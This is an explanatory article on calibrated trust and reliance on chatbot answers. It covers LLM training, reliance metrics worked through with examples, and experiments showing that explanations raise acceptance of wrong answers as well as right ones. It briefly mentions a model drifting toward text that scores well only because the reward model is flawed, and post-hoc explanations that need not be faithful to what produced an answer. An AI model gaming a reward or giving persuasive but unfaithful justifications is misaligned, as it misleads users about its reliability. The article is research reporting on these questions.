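# Calibrated trust in AI explanations and recommendations that resemble reasoning together

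## What a chatbot's reply contains and how it is produced

Calibrated trust in an AI system is trust that matches how often the system's answers are right. The subject has become pressing because chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary prose, seldom give only an answer. They also give reasons, recommend a course of action and invite a reply, much as a friend does when helping someone think through a problem. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied how well people judge such replies and how good the reasons in them are.

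For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot whether to sign a two-year lease at 1,150 a month or a one-year lease at 1,200. The chatbot's reply has four parts. It recommends the two-year lease, gives as its reason that the lower rent saves 1,200 over two years, adds "let's think this through", and finishes by asking how the tenant feels about committing for that long.

| Part of the reply | In the lease exchange |
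|---|---|
| Answer | The two-year lease costs less. |
| Explanation | The rent is 50 a month lower, which comes to 1,200 over 24 months. |
| Recommendation | Take the two-year lease. |
| Conversational move | "Let's think this through", and the question about committing for two years. |

The tenant can check the explanation in under a minute. Two years at 1,150 cost 27,600, two years at 1,200 cost 28,800, and the difference is 1,200. The answer is harder to check because it depends on the unstated assumption that the landlord would renew the one-year lease at the same rent. If the rent fell to 1,100 in the second year, the two options would cost the same, and if it rose, the longer lease would save more than 1,200. The tenant cannot look up next year's rent but can ask the landlord about it.

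The recommendation depends on more than cost. A tenant who had to leave a two-year lease after twelve months and still owed the remaining rent could pay 13,200 more than under the shorter lease. Arithmetic can't show how likely that is, though the tenant probably has a better idea than the chatbot. The conversational move makes no claim about leases, so it contains nothing to check, but it may affect how the other three parts come across.

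Most replies contain at least an answer and an explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that chatbots usually add supporting details to factual answers and derivations to mathematical ones.

### How a language model comes to write this way

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write a reply, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers shape the probabilities by training the model in stages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence, though developers vary it.

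Pretraining comes first and uses human text in bulk, often trillions of tokens. The developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the function, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i in the text, the tokens after the bar are the k tokens before it, and Θ stands for the parameters. The sum grows when the model gives a high probability to what people wrote next. Doing this well across so much text requires the parameters to encode grammar, many facts and the usual course of an argument. Most of the text comes from the web. Barolo (2026) reports in *From Tokens To Agents* that 85.3 per cent of Dolma, an openly documented collection of three trillion tokens, came from a public archive of web pages. The web is full of forum threads in which someone asks for advice and strangers give it with reasons, so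 the pattern of the lease reply is probably already in the training text. But a model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it might follow the tenant's question with an answer or with more questions from other tenants.

Training on example dialogues makes a model likely to continue a prompt with an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) further trained GPT-3, a pretrained OpenAI model, on demonstrations, which are prompts for which paid workers wrote the desired reply. Developers now supplement such human examples with replies written by larger models. They also use this stage to set the model's tone. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a company can make its customer service bot formal or casual. A model can learn to use a phrase like "let's think this through" in the same way.

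In the next stage of training, Ouyang and colleagues showed workers different replies to the same prompt and recorded which ones they preferred. They used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and produces a single score, higher for the kind of reply that workers had favoured. The score reflects what people preferred, so an incorrect reply can still score well. The researchers then adjusted the language model so that its replies scored higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the version trained on demonstrations. Without the penalty, a language model can drift towards text that scores well only because the reward model has flaws.

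Because human judgements are slow to collect, developers increasingly let a stronger AI model do part of the comparing, according to van Duijn and colleagues. People are still involved, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company uses outside workers for.

Kim and colleagues suspect that chatbots explain so much because of this stage. People tend to like longer and more detailed explanations, so training on their preferences would lead the model to produce them. This is a reasonable inference from psychological research, though Kim and colleagues did not test it by training models on different ratings. Developers can also use preference data to encourage concise answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data and code are all public,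 and for the ordinary chat version the developers adjusted the length of replies in the preference data for this purpose. How much explanation the tenant gets therefore depends partly on developers' choices about data.

### Reasoning traces and their summaries

Users of earlier models often got better answers to hard problems by asking for the steps as well as the result. Developers then trained models to write out steps without being asked, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. The text that such a model generates before its final answer is called a reasoning trace. For the lease question, a trace might contain calculations of the two totals, a mention of a possible rent increase that is then dropped, and a couple of versions of the advice.

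The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a model called R1, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes in two steps. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of long step-by-step reasoning, which taught it to write its reasoning between a pair of markers and then give the answer. When the developers skipped this step, the output tended to mix languages or fall into repetitive loops. DeepSeek then used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model makes several attempts at a problem with a known solution, a program checks each attempt and returns +1 or −1, and training makes the successful attempts more probable relative to the failed ones.

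Ettinger and colleagues tested the reasoning version of their 32-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Its score rose from 66.2 per cent after training on example traces to 70.7 per cent after preference training and 78.1 per cent after extended reinforcement learning.

This kind of checker needs an answer key. It could mark the tenant's figure of 1,200 right or wrong, but it couldn't mark the recommendation, because no key lists which lease a given person should sign. Ettinger and colleagues did extend reinforcement learning to general conversation, where the reward has to come from something other than a known solution. Developers therefore have the most reliable training signal for the part of the lease reply that the tenant can most easily check, while the advice comes more from training on examples and ratings.

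Users of the leading commercial models do not normally see the trace. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers from the period of GPT-5.5, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and OpenAI keeps the raw text hidden. In one sample record, the model generated 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the visible reply was about a seventh of the output. Developers can request a summary of the trace. In the guide's example, which asks for the capital of France, the summary reads like a person's remarks on work in progress ("I want to keep it brief and to the point") and mentions that a hint of the city's charm might be nice. The answer is a single plain sentence naming Paris.

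The other large companies do much the same. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace, a different model from the one that answers writes the summary, and on the newest models the summary is also hidden unless the developer asks for it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the reasoning with an optional summary. The main exceptions are models that anyone can download. DeepSeek R1 exposes its full trace, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to handle the raw text from the company's own downloadable models. All these documents concern the programming interface, and a finished app may show its users more or less than the interface's default. Still, a tenant who opens a "thinking" panel above the lease recommendation is most likely reading one model's summary of another model's text. Whether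 the full trace would accurately record what led to the answer is a separate and disputed question.

### How this differs from earlier explainable AI

Explainable AI was a research field before chatbots became common, and its explanations looked quite different from a chatbot's. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), the field developed around systems built for one narrow task. Typical explanations were saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that most influenced a prediction, and feature importance scores, which assign a number to each input.

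Suppose the tenant's letting agency uses a program to predict which applicants will fall behind on the rent. An older kind of explanation would show the agent a list of weighted inputs, in which past arrears raised the predicted risk a good deal and a steady salary lowered it somewhat. The list describes the program but gives no argument that this applicant will miss a payment, and an agent needs some training to read it. However, if the program relies heavily on something irrelevant, such as the applicant's postcode, the agent can notice this and discount the prediction.

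The chatbot's explanation is about leases. Anyone can follow it, but it does not show which features of the question or the training data produced the recommendation. Kim and colleagues similarly say that the explanation in a chatbot's reply concerns why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. The tenant can therefore use the explanation to check the calculation, but not to find out whether the chatbot would have recommended the longer lease to anyone who asked.

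Palod and colleagues describe the older systems as reliable but opaque, so the task was to win users' trust by translating the machine's workings into familiar terms. They argue that chatbots reverse the situation, because they readily produce palatable explanations but are not guaranteed to be right. This somewhat overstates the reliability of the older systems, which also made mistakes, and Kim and colleagues note that relying too much on AI is not a new problem. But Palod and colleagues are right that explanations an ordinary person can read, which used to be hard to get, now come with every reply.

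Barolo, writing for researchers who use these models, describes two common reactions to them. Some people believe they are talking to a partner that understands and reasons, and trust the output too readily. Others dismiss the technology as too complex or unreliable for serious work. Neither reaction depends on whether a particular answer is right, and the form of a reply may not show whether it is. If the chatbot had wrongly put the saving at 2,400, its reply would have had the same four parts and the same friendly tone. A tenant could have caught the error by multiplying 50 by 24, but one who took the stated reason and the follow-up question as signs of care might well have signed. The question is whether replies of this form help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, or only make them more likely to accept any answer.

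## Trust, reliance and calibration, and how each is measured

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is whether a person accepts, uses or rejects an answer. For example, a tenant might sign a two-year lease that a chatbot recommended without trusting the chatbot, because the landlord wanted an answer that afternoon.

The distinction comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Vulnerability is part of the definition because trust matters only to someone who could lose something if the agent fails.

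Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. A person's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, trust shapes what they intend to do, and circumstances affect whether they act on that intention. A factory operator may trust an automatic controller and still run the process by hand because there is no time to switch the controller on or because setting it up takes more work than it saves. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse case, in which a customer distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

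The tenant could trust the chatbot without relying on it, or the reverse. A tenant who trusts it completely might still ring the landlord about next year's rent because two years is a long commitment. One who distrusts chatbots might sign anyway because the landlord's deadline leaves no time to look into it. According to Lee and See, people tend to rely on automation they trust, so trust and reliance often go together. But a researcher who measures only one can't safely infer the other.

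### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Lee and See wanted to explain why people trust automation too much in some cases and too little in others. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

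The aim is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust.

A single overall level of trust may still be too crude. Lee and See add that trust should have good resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and that it should be specific to the function and the moment. Suppose the chatbot is nearly always right about multiplication and often wrong about local tenancy law. A tenant who trusts it equally on both may be well calibrated on average, yet trust its multiplication too little and its legal answers too much.

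Trust can also be calibrated without being warranted, because warranted trust rests on good evidence that the system is reliable. Suppose a tenant believes, because a chatbot writes warmly, that four in five of its answers are right, and this happens to be true. The tenant's trust is calibrated by luck, and it would be just as high in an equally warm chatbot that was right half the time.

Lee and See group the evidence about whether to trust a system into performance (what it has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Each kind is hard for a chatbot user to get. Users have to check answers to learn about performance, and the explanation in a reply seldom describes how the system works.

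People who are disposed to trust automation do not necessarily trust it more than is warranted. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment that measured people's general complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. One experiment can't establish that trusting people are generally more alert, but it is a reason not to infer carelessness from a high trust score.

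### Three users of the same assistant

Calibration is also different from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones case by case. Suppose an assistant gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong. User A accepts all 100 answers. User B accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. User C accepts 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones.

Let R and W be the numbers of right and wrong answers the assistant gives, and r and w the numbers of each that a user accepts. Four measures follow:

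Acceptance rate = (r + w) / (R + W)

Over-reliance = w / W

Under-reliance = (R − r) / R

False trust = w / (r + w)

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 80% | 78% |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 80% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| False trust | 20% | 20% | 7.7% |
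| Correct judgements, of 100 | 80 | 68 | 86 |

The last row counts right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected.

User B's acceptance rate equals the assistant's accuracy, which looks like perfect calibration. But B accepted 80 per cent of the right answers and also 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Someone who ignored the answers and rolled a five-sided die, rejecting whenever it landed on one, would expect the same result. B's rejections caught four errors at the price of 16 good answers, so B made fewer correct judgements than A, who rejected nothing. (Whether A's blanket acceptance could be a reasonable policy is a separate matter.)

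A simple measure of discrimination is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, r/R − w/W. It is zero for A and B and 60 percentage points for C, so only C accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

Over-reliance and false trust are easy to confuse because both are based on the number of wrong answers a person accepted. Over-reliance is that number divided by all the wrong answers, while false trust is that number divided by all the answers the person accepted. The names also vary between studies. Palod and colleagues define false trust in the same way but call the over-reliance rate "misjudgment". They also report precision, which is one minus false trust.

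None of these figures is enough alone. A user who accepted only the answer to one easy sum and rejected the other 99 answers would have a false trust of zero, but would also have rejected 79 of the 80 right answers.

### Why false trust depends on the AI's accuracy

False trust has a further weakness, which comes out when the formula is rewritten in terms of rates. Let p be the share of the assistant's answers that are right, h the share of right answers the user accepts, and f the over-reliance rate. Then:

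False trust = f(1 − p) / [hp + f(1 − p)]

For User C, h is 0.9 and f is 0.3. Suppose C keeps the same h and f while using assistants of different quality, and A still accepts everything.

| Assistant's accuracy | False trust, User A | False trust, User C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 7.7% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.7% |

C's false trust falls from 25 to 1.7 per cent even though C's judgement does not improve. A has lower false trust with the best assistant than C has with the assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time, so comparing those two numbers would make A, who never rejects anything, look like the better judge.

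This matters when interpreting experiments, because researchers choose how often the AI is wrong. Palod and colleagues deliberately gave each participant four right and four wrong answers, because false trust is rare when an AI is nearly always right, and every kind of explanation would then appear to work. Their comparisons between explanations are fair because the accuracy was the same throughout. But a false trust of 40 per cent in such an experiment does not mean that 40 per cent of the answers people accept from chatbots in daily life are wrong.

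Over-reliance and under-reliance are easier to compare across studies because neither formula includes the assistant's accuracy. Both can still vary for the same person as accuracy changes, since users may become less watchful when errors are rare, and the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to spot.

### Separating persuasion from agreement

All the measures so far count acceptances, and a person may accept an answer simply because they had already reached it. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, proposed a pair of measures that deal with this. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Researchers count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes:

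| First answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changes | Correct AI reliance (CAIR) |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first answer | Incorrect self-reliance (ISR) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first answer | Correct self-reliance (CSR) |
| Right | Wrong | Changes | Over-reliance (OR) |

The paired measures are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

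RAIR = CAIR / (CAIR + ISR)

RSR = CSR / (CSR + OR)

RAIR is the share of good corrections that the person accepted, and RSR is the share of bad corrections that the person rejected. Someone who judges advice perfectly scores 100 per cent on both. "Over-reliance" has a narrower meaning here than in the three-user example because it excludes wrong answers that the person gave before seeing the advice.

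User C's record shows what the extra step adds. Suppose the 100 questions each have two options, and C never changed a first answer. C would then have agreed with 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones from the start, and kept a different answer on the other 22. RSR would be 14 out of 14 and RAIR zero out of 8. C's apparent skill at judging the assistant would reflect only C's own knowledge, because C would have given the same answers without the assistant.

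Suppose instead that C was right on only 56 questions at first. Where the assistant was right and C was wrong, C switched to the assistant's answer in 32 of 40 cases, a RAIR of 80 per cent. Where the assistant was wrong and C was right, C kept the original answer in 14 of 16 cases, an RSR of 87.5 per cent. C again accepted 72 right and 6 wrong answers from the assistant, but this time C's number of correct answers rose from 56 to 86, more than the assistant got right alone.

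Simpler measures show part of this difference. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses an agreement fraction, which is how often a person agrees with the advice, and a switch fraction, which is how often the person adopts the advice after first disagreeing. C's agreement fraction is 78 per cent in both scenarios, but the switch fraction is zero in the scenario where C never switches and about 61 per cent in the other. The switch fraction doesn't show whether the switches were good, so the paper also reports RAIR and RSR.

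Schemmer and colleagues argue for recording the first answer on ethical grounds, because it matters whether an AI led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes that researchers know what the person would have predicted without the AI, which they need to calculate the best result the person and AI could reach together.

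The method is a poor fit for the many people who ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer yet. Asking them to commit to an answer first may change how they treat the AI's answer. RAIR and RSR are therefore best suited to experiments on questions that participants can attempt themselves. If tenants have no prior view about leases, researchers may only be able to measure how often they accept correct answers and how often they accept incorrect ones.

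### What questionnaires miss

Trust is an attitude, so researchers typically measure it by asking participants to rate how much they trust the system after using it. But Users A, B and C could all give the assistant four points out of five, because a rating of the whole system doesn't record which answers each person believed. It therefore can't show discrimination, and it can show calibration only if the points on the scale correspond to how often the assistant is right.

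Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that objectively measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty of the experiments also collected subjective ratings. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate, and that researchers have not agreed on a common set of behavioural measures to use instead. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) similarly notes that higher self-reported trust does not necessarily go with better reliance.

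Ratings can also reflect the wrong qualities. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed participants two responses to the same query, one of objectively higher quality, and asked which was more trustworthy. Many chose the worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable, all qualities that a false answer can have.

Questionnaires are still useful because asking tenants why they signed would distinguish the one who signed under pressure from one who signed with confidence, which behaviour alone would not. Researchers can also be more exact and ask how likely the person thinks it is that a particular answer is right. Repeating this over many answers lets them measure both calibration and discrimination.

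### The gap between a model's confidence and people's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied 301 people in the United States to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Their paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

For multiple-choice questions, which they gave to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, the researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. For trivia questions, which they gave to GPT-4o mini, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Participants did not see these probabilities. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's explanations of its answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

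Steyvers and colleagues then scored both sets of estimates in the same way. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence, and acc(Bₘ) is the share that were right. A score of zero means perfect calibration. Overconfidence and underconfidence count equally.

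For discrimination they used the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUC = [1 / (N₊ × N₋)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the person's confidence in a given right answer and a given wrong one, and I is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Ties normally count as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If acceptance counts as high confidence and rejection as low, Users A and B score 0.5 and User C scores 0.8. If an assistant was right 80 per cent of the time and a person gave every answer an 80 per cent chance of being right, the person would have a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5.

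| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities contained considerable information about which were right. People also rated the answers to multiple-choice questions much too highly. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging the answers.

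The gap in discrimination is a firmer finding than the gap in calibration, which nearly vanishes for GPT-4o mini and varies with the questions people saw. The researchers chose questions spread across all levels of model confidence, so many were hard. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 63 per cent of the trivia questions in the experiment, but 85 per cent of the 5,000 they were drawn from. Someone who expected it to be right about 80 per cent of the time would look overconfident in the experiment and slightly underconfident on the larger set.

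A second round of experiments varied the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was either long, short or just a statement of the answer and the certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare statements had about nine.

People rated short explanations higher than bare statements, and long explanations higher still. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no difference by about four to one. If the chatbot had added three paragraphs on moving costs and the rental market to a miscalculated saving, the tenant would probably have been surer of it.

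The effect of length on people's decisions may be less straightforward. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants chose answers after reading a model's output. When the model was wrong, they answered correctly more often after medium-length outputs than after short or long ones. The short outputs may have given them too little to examine. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence rather than choices, so the two sets of results are compatible.

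Wording about certainty helped when it was accurate. Steyvers and colleagues selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, as if the system had said "I am not sure" only when its probability was low. On those ratings, people's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. The researchers set the cut-offs using the same data, which may somewhat exaggerate the improvement, but other cut-offs gave similar results.

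Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved discrimination, but it did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions.

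### Whether later models change the picture

The models in that study are old, and later ones are much more accurate. Greater accuracy alone reduces overconfidence. A person who gives every answer an 85 per cent chance of being correct is far too confident in a model that is right half the time, but only slightly off about one that is right 90 per cent of the time. As with User B, this drop in overconfidence would not mean that the person had learned to spot the model's errors.

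The evidence is mixed on whether models have become better judges of their own answers. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, though reasoning models give more nuanced estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the confidence that models state in words by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

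Discrimination, or separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence, is a problem for models too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model with an AUC of 0.71, which is about the average in the published research. If 25 of every 100 answers are wrong and the model withholds its least confident answers until only 5 per cent of the rest are wrong, it also withholds about 39 of its 75 right answers (52 per cent). Users would receive about 36 right answers and two wrong ones.

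One reason may be that a model's stated confidence partly reflects its commitment to an answer. Steyvers and colleagues similarly suggested that once a model has written an answer, the most likely explanation to follow is one that supports it, however probable the answer was beforehand. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how well stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer or abstain with how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Confidence predicted the decision to stand by the answer better in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset. In all 16, the models did abstain more often after wrong answers than after right ones, so abstentions gave some indication of error.

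These results show a limit to what users can gain from reading a model's confidence correctly. They also matter for measuring reliance. Some studies count reliance as appropriate when people follow confident advice, but *Are You Really Sure?* assesses reliance by whether the advice was correct, because an AI's confidence may not reflect its correctness.

These newer studies all measure models rather than users, and a better-calibrated model helps users only if they are shown how confident it is. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' probabilities contained useful information about likely errors, but the explanations people read conveyed very little of it.

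## What an explanation explains, and how it changes people's judgement

Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant, "Take the two-year lease, because it saves you 1,200." "Because" could introduce either a reason to believe the longer lease is cheaper or the cause of the chatbot's recommendation.

The reason explains the answer, and it would be just as good coming from a neighbour or a leaflet. An explanation of the output describes what made the model produce the recommendation. Perhaps the tenant named the two-year lease first, or most advice about leases in the training text favours fixing a low rent. Either could have led the model to recommend the longer lease and then produce arithmetic to support it. To find out, the tenant could ask again with the leases in the other order, or with the longer lease at 1,250 a month, and see whether the recommendation changes.

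A friend who says the same sentence is usually both giving a reason and reporting what persuaded them, so the tenant would expect different advice if the rents were different. People do rationalise, but this expectation is mostly sound. The chatbot's sentence has the same grammar, so it is natural to read it the same way.

One participant in the experiment by Kim and colleagues seems to have mistaken a defence of an answer for an account of how the model reached it. The participant complained that one-sentence answers from a fictional model called Theta "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion". The longer replies could not have explained that either, because the researchers had supplied the conclusions. For every question, they told ChatGPT to defend the right answer in one reply and the wrong answer in another. This one comment shows that the mistake can happen, but not how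 common it is.

For a single decision, the confusion may do little harm. Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that people often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards by slower reasoning. Such a justification is not faithful to how they found the answer, but it can still be sound, and a listener can check it. The confusion does harm when the tenant draws conclusions about the model. A tenant who believes that the chatbot weighed the costs will expect its advice to change when the costs do, and may take the calculation as a sign that it weighed everything else as carefully.

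### The argument that explanations improve calibration

Researchers have long hoped that explanations would help people decide when to trust an AI. The argument needs four premises:

1. Wrong answers come with visibly weaker reasons than right answers.
2. Users are able to see the weakness.
3. Users look for it.
4. Users who find it act on it by rejecting the answer.

If all four hold, explanations will lead people to reject more wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. This improves discrimination, and it should also improve calibration because people lose confidence in the answers that deserve less of it.

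Modest failures at each step add up. Suppose that 70 per cent of wrong answers come with visibly weak reasons, that users can see the weakness in 70 per cent of those cases, and so on for the remaining steps. Explanations would then expose about 24 per cent of the errors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). They might also make the other 76 per cent more convincing, since people tend to believe a claim more when it comes with a reason. Whether explanations help overall depends on which effect is larger.

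Early experiments seemed to show that explanations helped people make better decisions. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in the studies they reviewed was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time and the AI 87.0 per cent. People who saw the AI's predictions and explanations were right 74.6 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by agreeing with the AI every time.

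Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some of their 1,626 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Every participant with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted influential words for reviews and a short written argument for LSAT questions.

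People with AI help did better than either the AI or unaided people on all three tasks, but explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than the AI's confidence score alone. On beer reviews, participants scored 88 per cent with explanations of the AI's answer and 89 per cent with only the confidence score. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, these explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average scores don't show. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people found the AI's mistakes there obvious.

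This was good evidence about the AI systems of the time, but the AI could not write its own arguments for the LSAT questions, so the researchers wrote them. They gave the arguments for wrong options the same tone and concision as those for right ones, which ruled out the possibility that wrong answers would come with visibly weaker reasons. Later experiments had to test whether the result would hold for chatbots, which write their own arguments.

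### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions in June 2024. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They thought aloud as they worked, and the explanations, sources, and contradictory statements in ChatGPT's replies seemed to affect them.

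The researchers then tested these features on 308 adults in the United States. They wrote questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and kept 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Each participant answered eight of these questions with a reply from "Theta" on screen. The replies varied in whether they were right, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included three clickable sources, and each participant saw all eight combinations once. Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this and received no feedback.

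| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages accuracy over the right and wrong replies. Participants who saw only the answer did worse than chance because the wrong answer to each question sounded more plausible than the right one. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to everyday use of chatbots, but the differences between the rows are informative.

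Averaged over replies with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 70 to 79 per cent and with wrong answers from 73 to 80 per cent. In Kim and colleagues' logistic regression, which allowed for differences between participants and between questions, adding an explanation to a right answer without sources multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.60, standard error 0.19). The effect was not significantly different for wrong answers. Explanations also made participants more confident, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was right and by 0.55 points when it was wrong.

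Sources had a more useful effect. Adding them to an answer without an explanation raised agreement when Theta was right and lowered it by ten percentage points when Theta was wrong. The difference between the two effects was statistically clear (interaction −0.83, standard error 0.27). The sources were real pages and mostly accurate, so the benefit might not carry over to a chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented ones.

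Participants also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. One reply said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which puts the share at just under half. Participants still agreed with 69.7 per cent of such answers, even though the replies gave them grounds to disagree. They agreed with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers that had consistent explanations and about 73 per cent of those that had none. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, which occurred in the replies to only three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the gap.

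### How visible the weakness is

Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each of Theta's replies justified its answer. Replies with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Either the reasons for wrong answers were as good as those for right ones, or participants could not tell that they were worse.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did, so a careful reader could have caught a quarter of the errors without knowing anything about the subject. Catching the other nine would have required outside knowledge or some other clue.

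Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, examined this premise across many models and questions. Judges decided whether an answer was right, first from the question and answer alone and then with the model's reasons added. Each answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it was right and whether the judgement without reasons was correct. The overall score averages, over the four groups, how often the judgement was correct once the reasons were visible:

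v = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)
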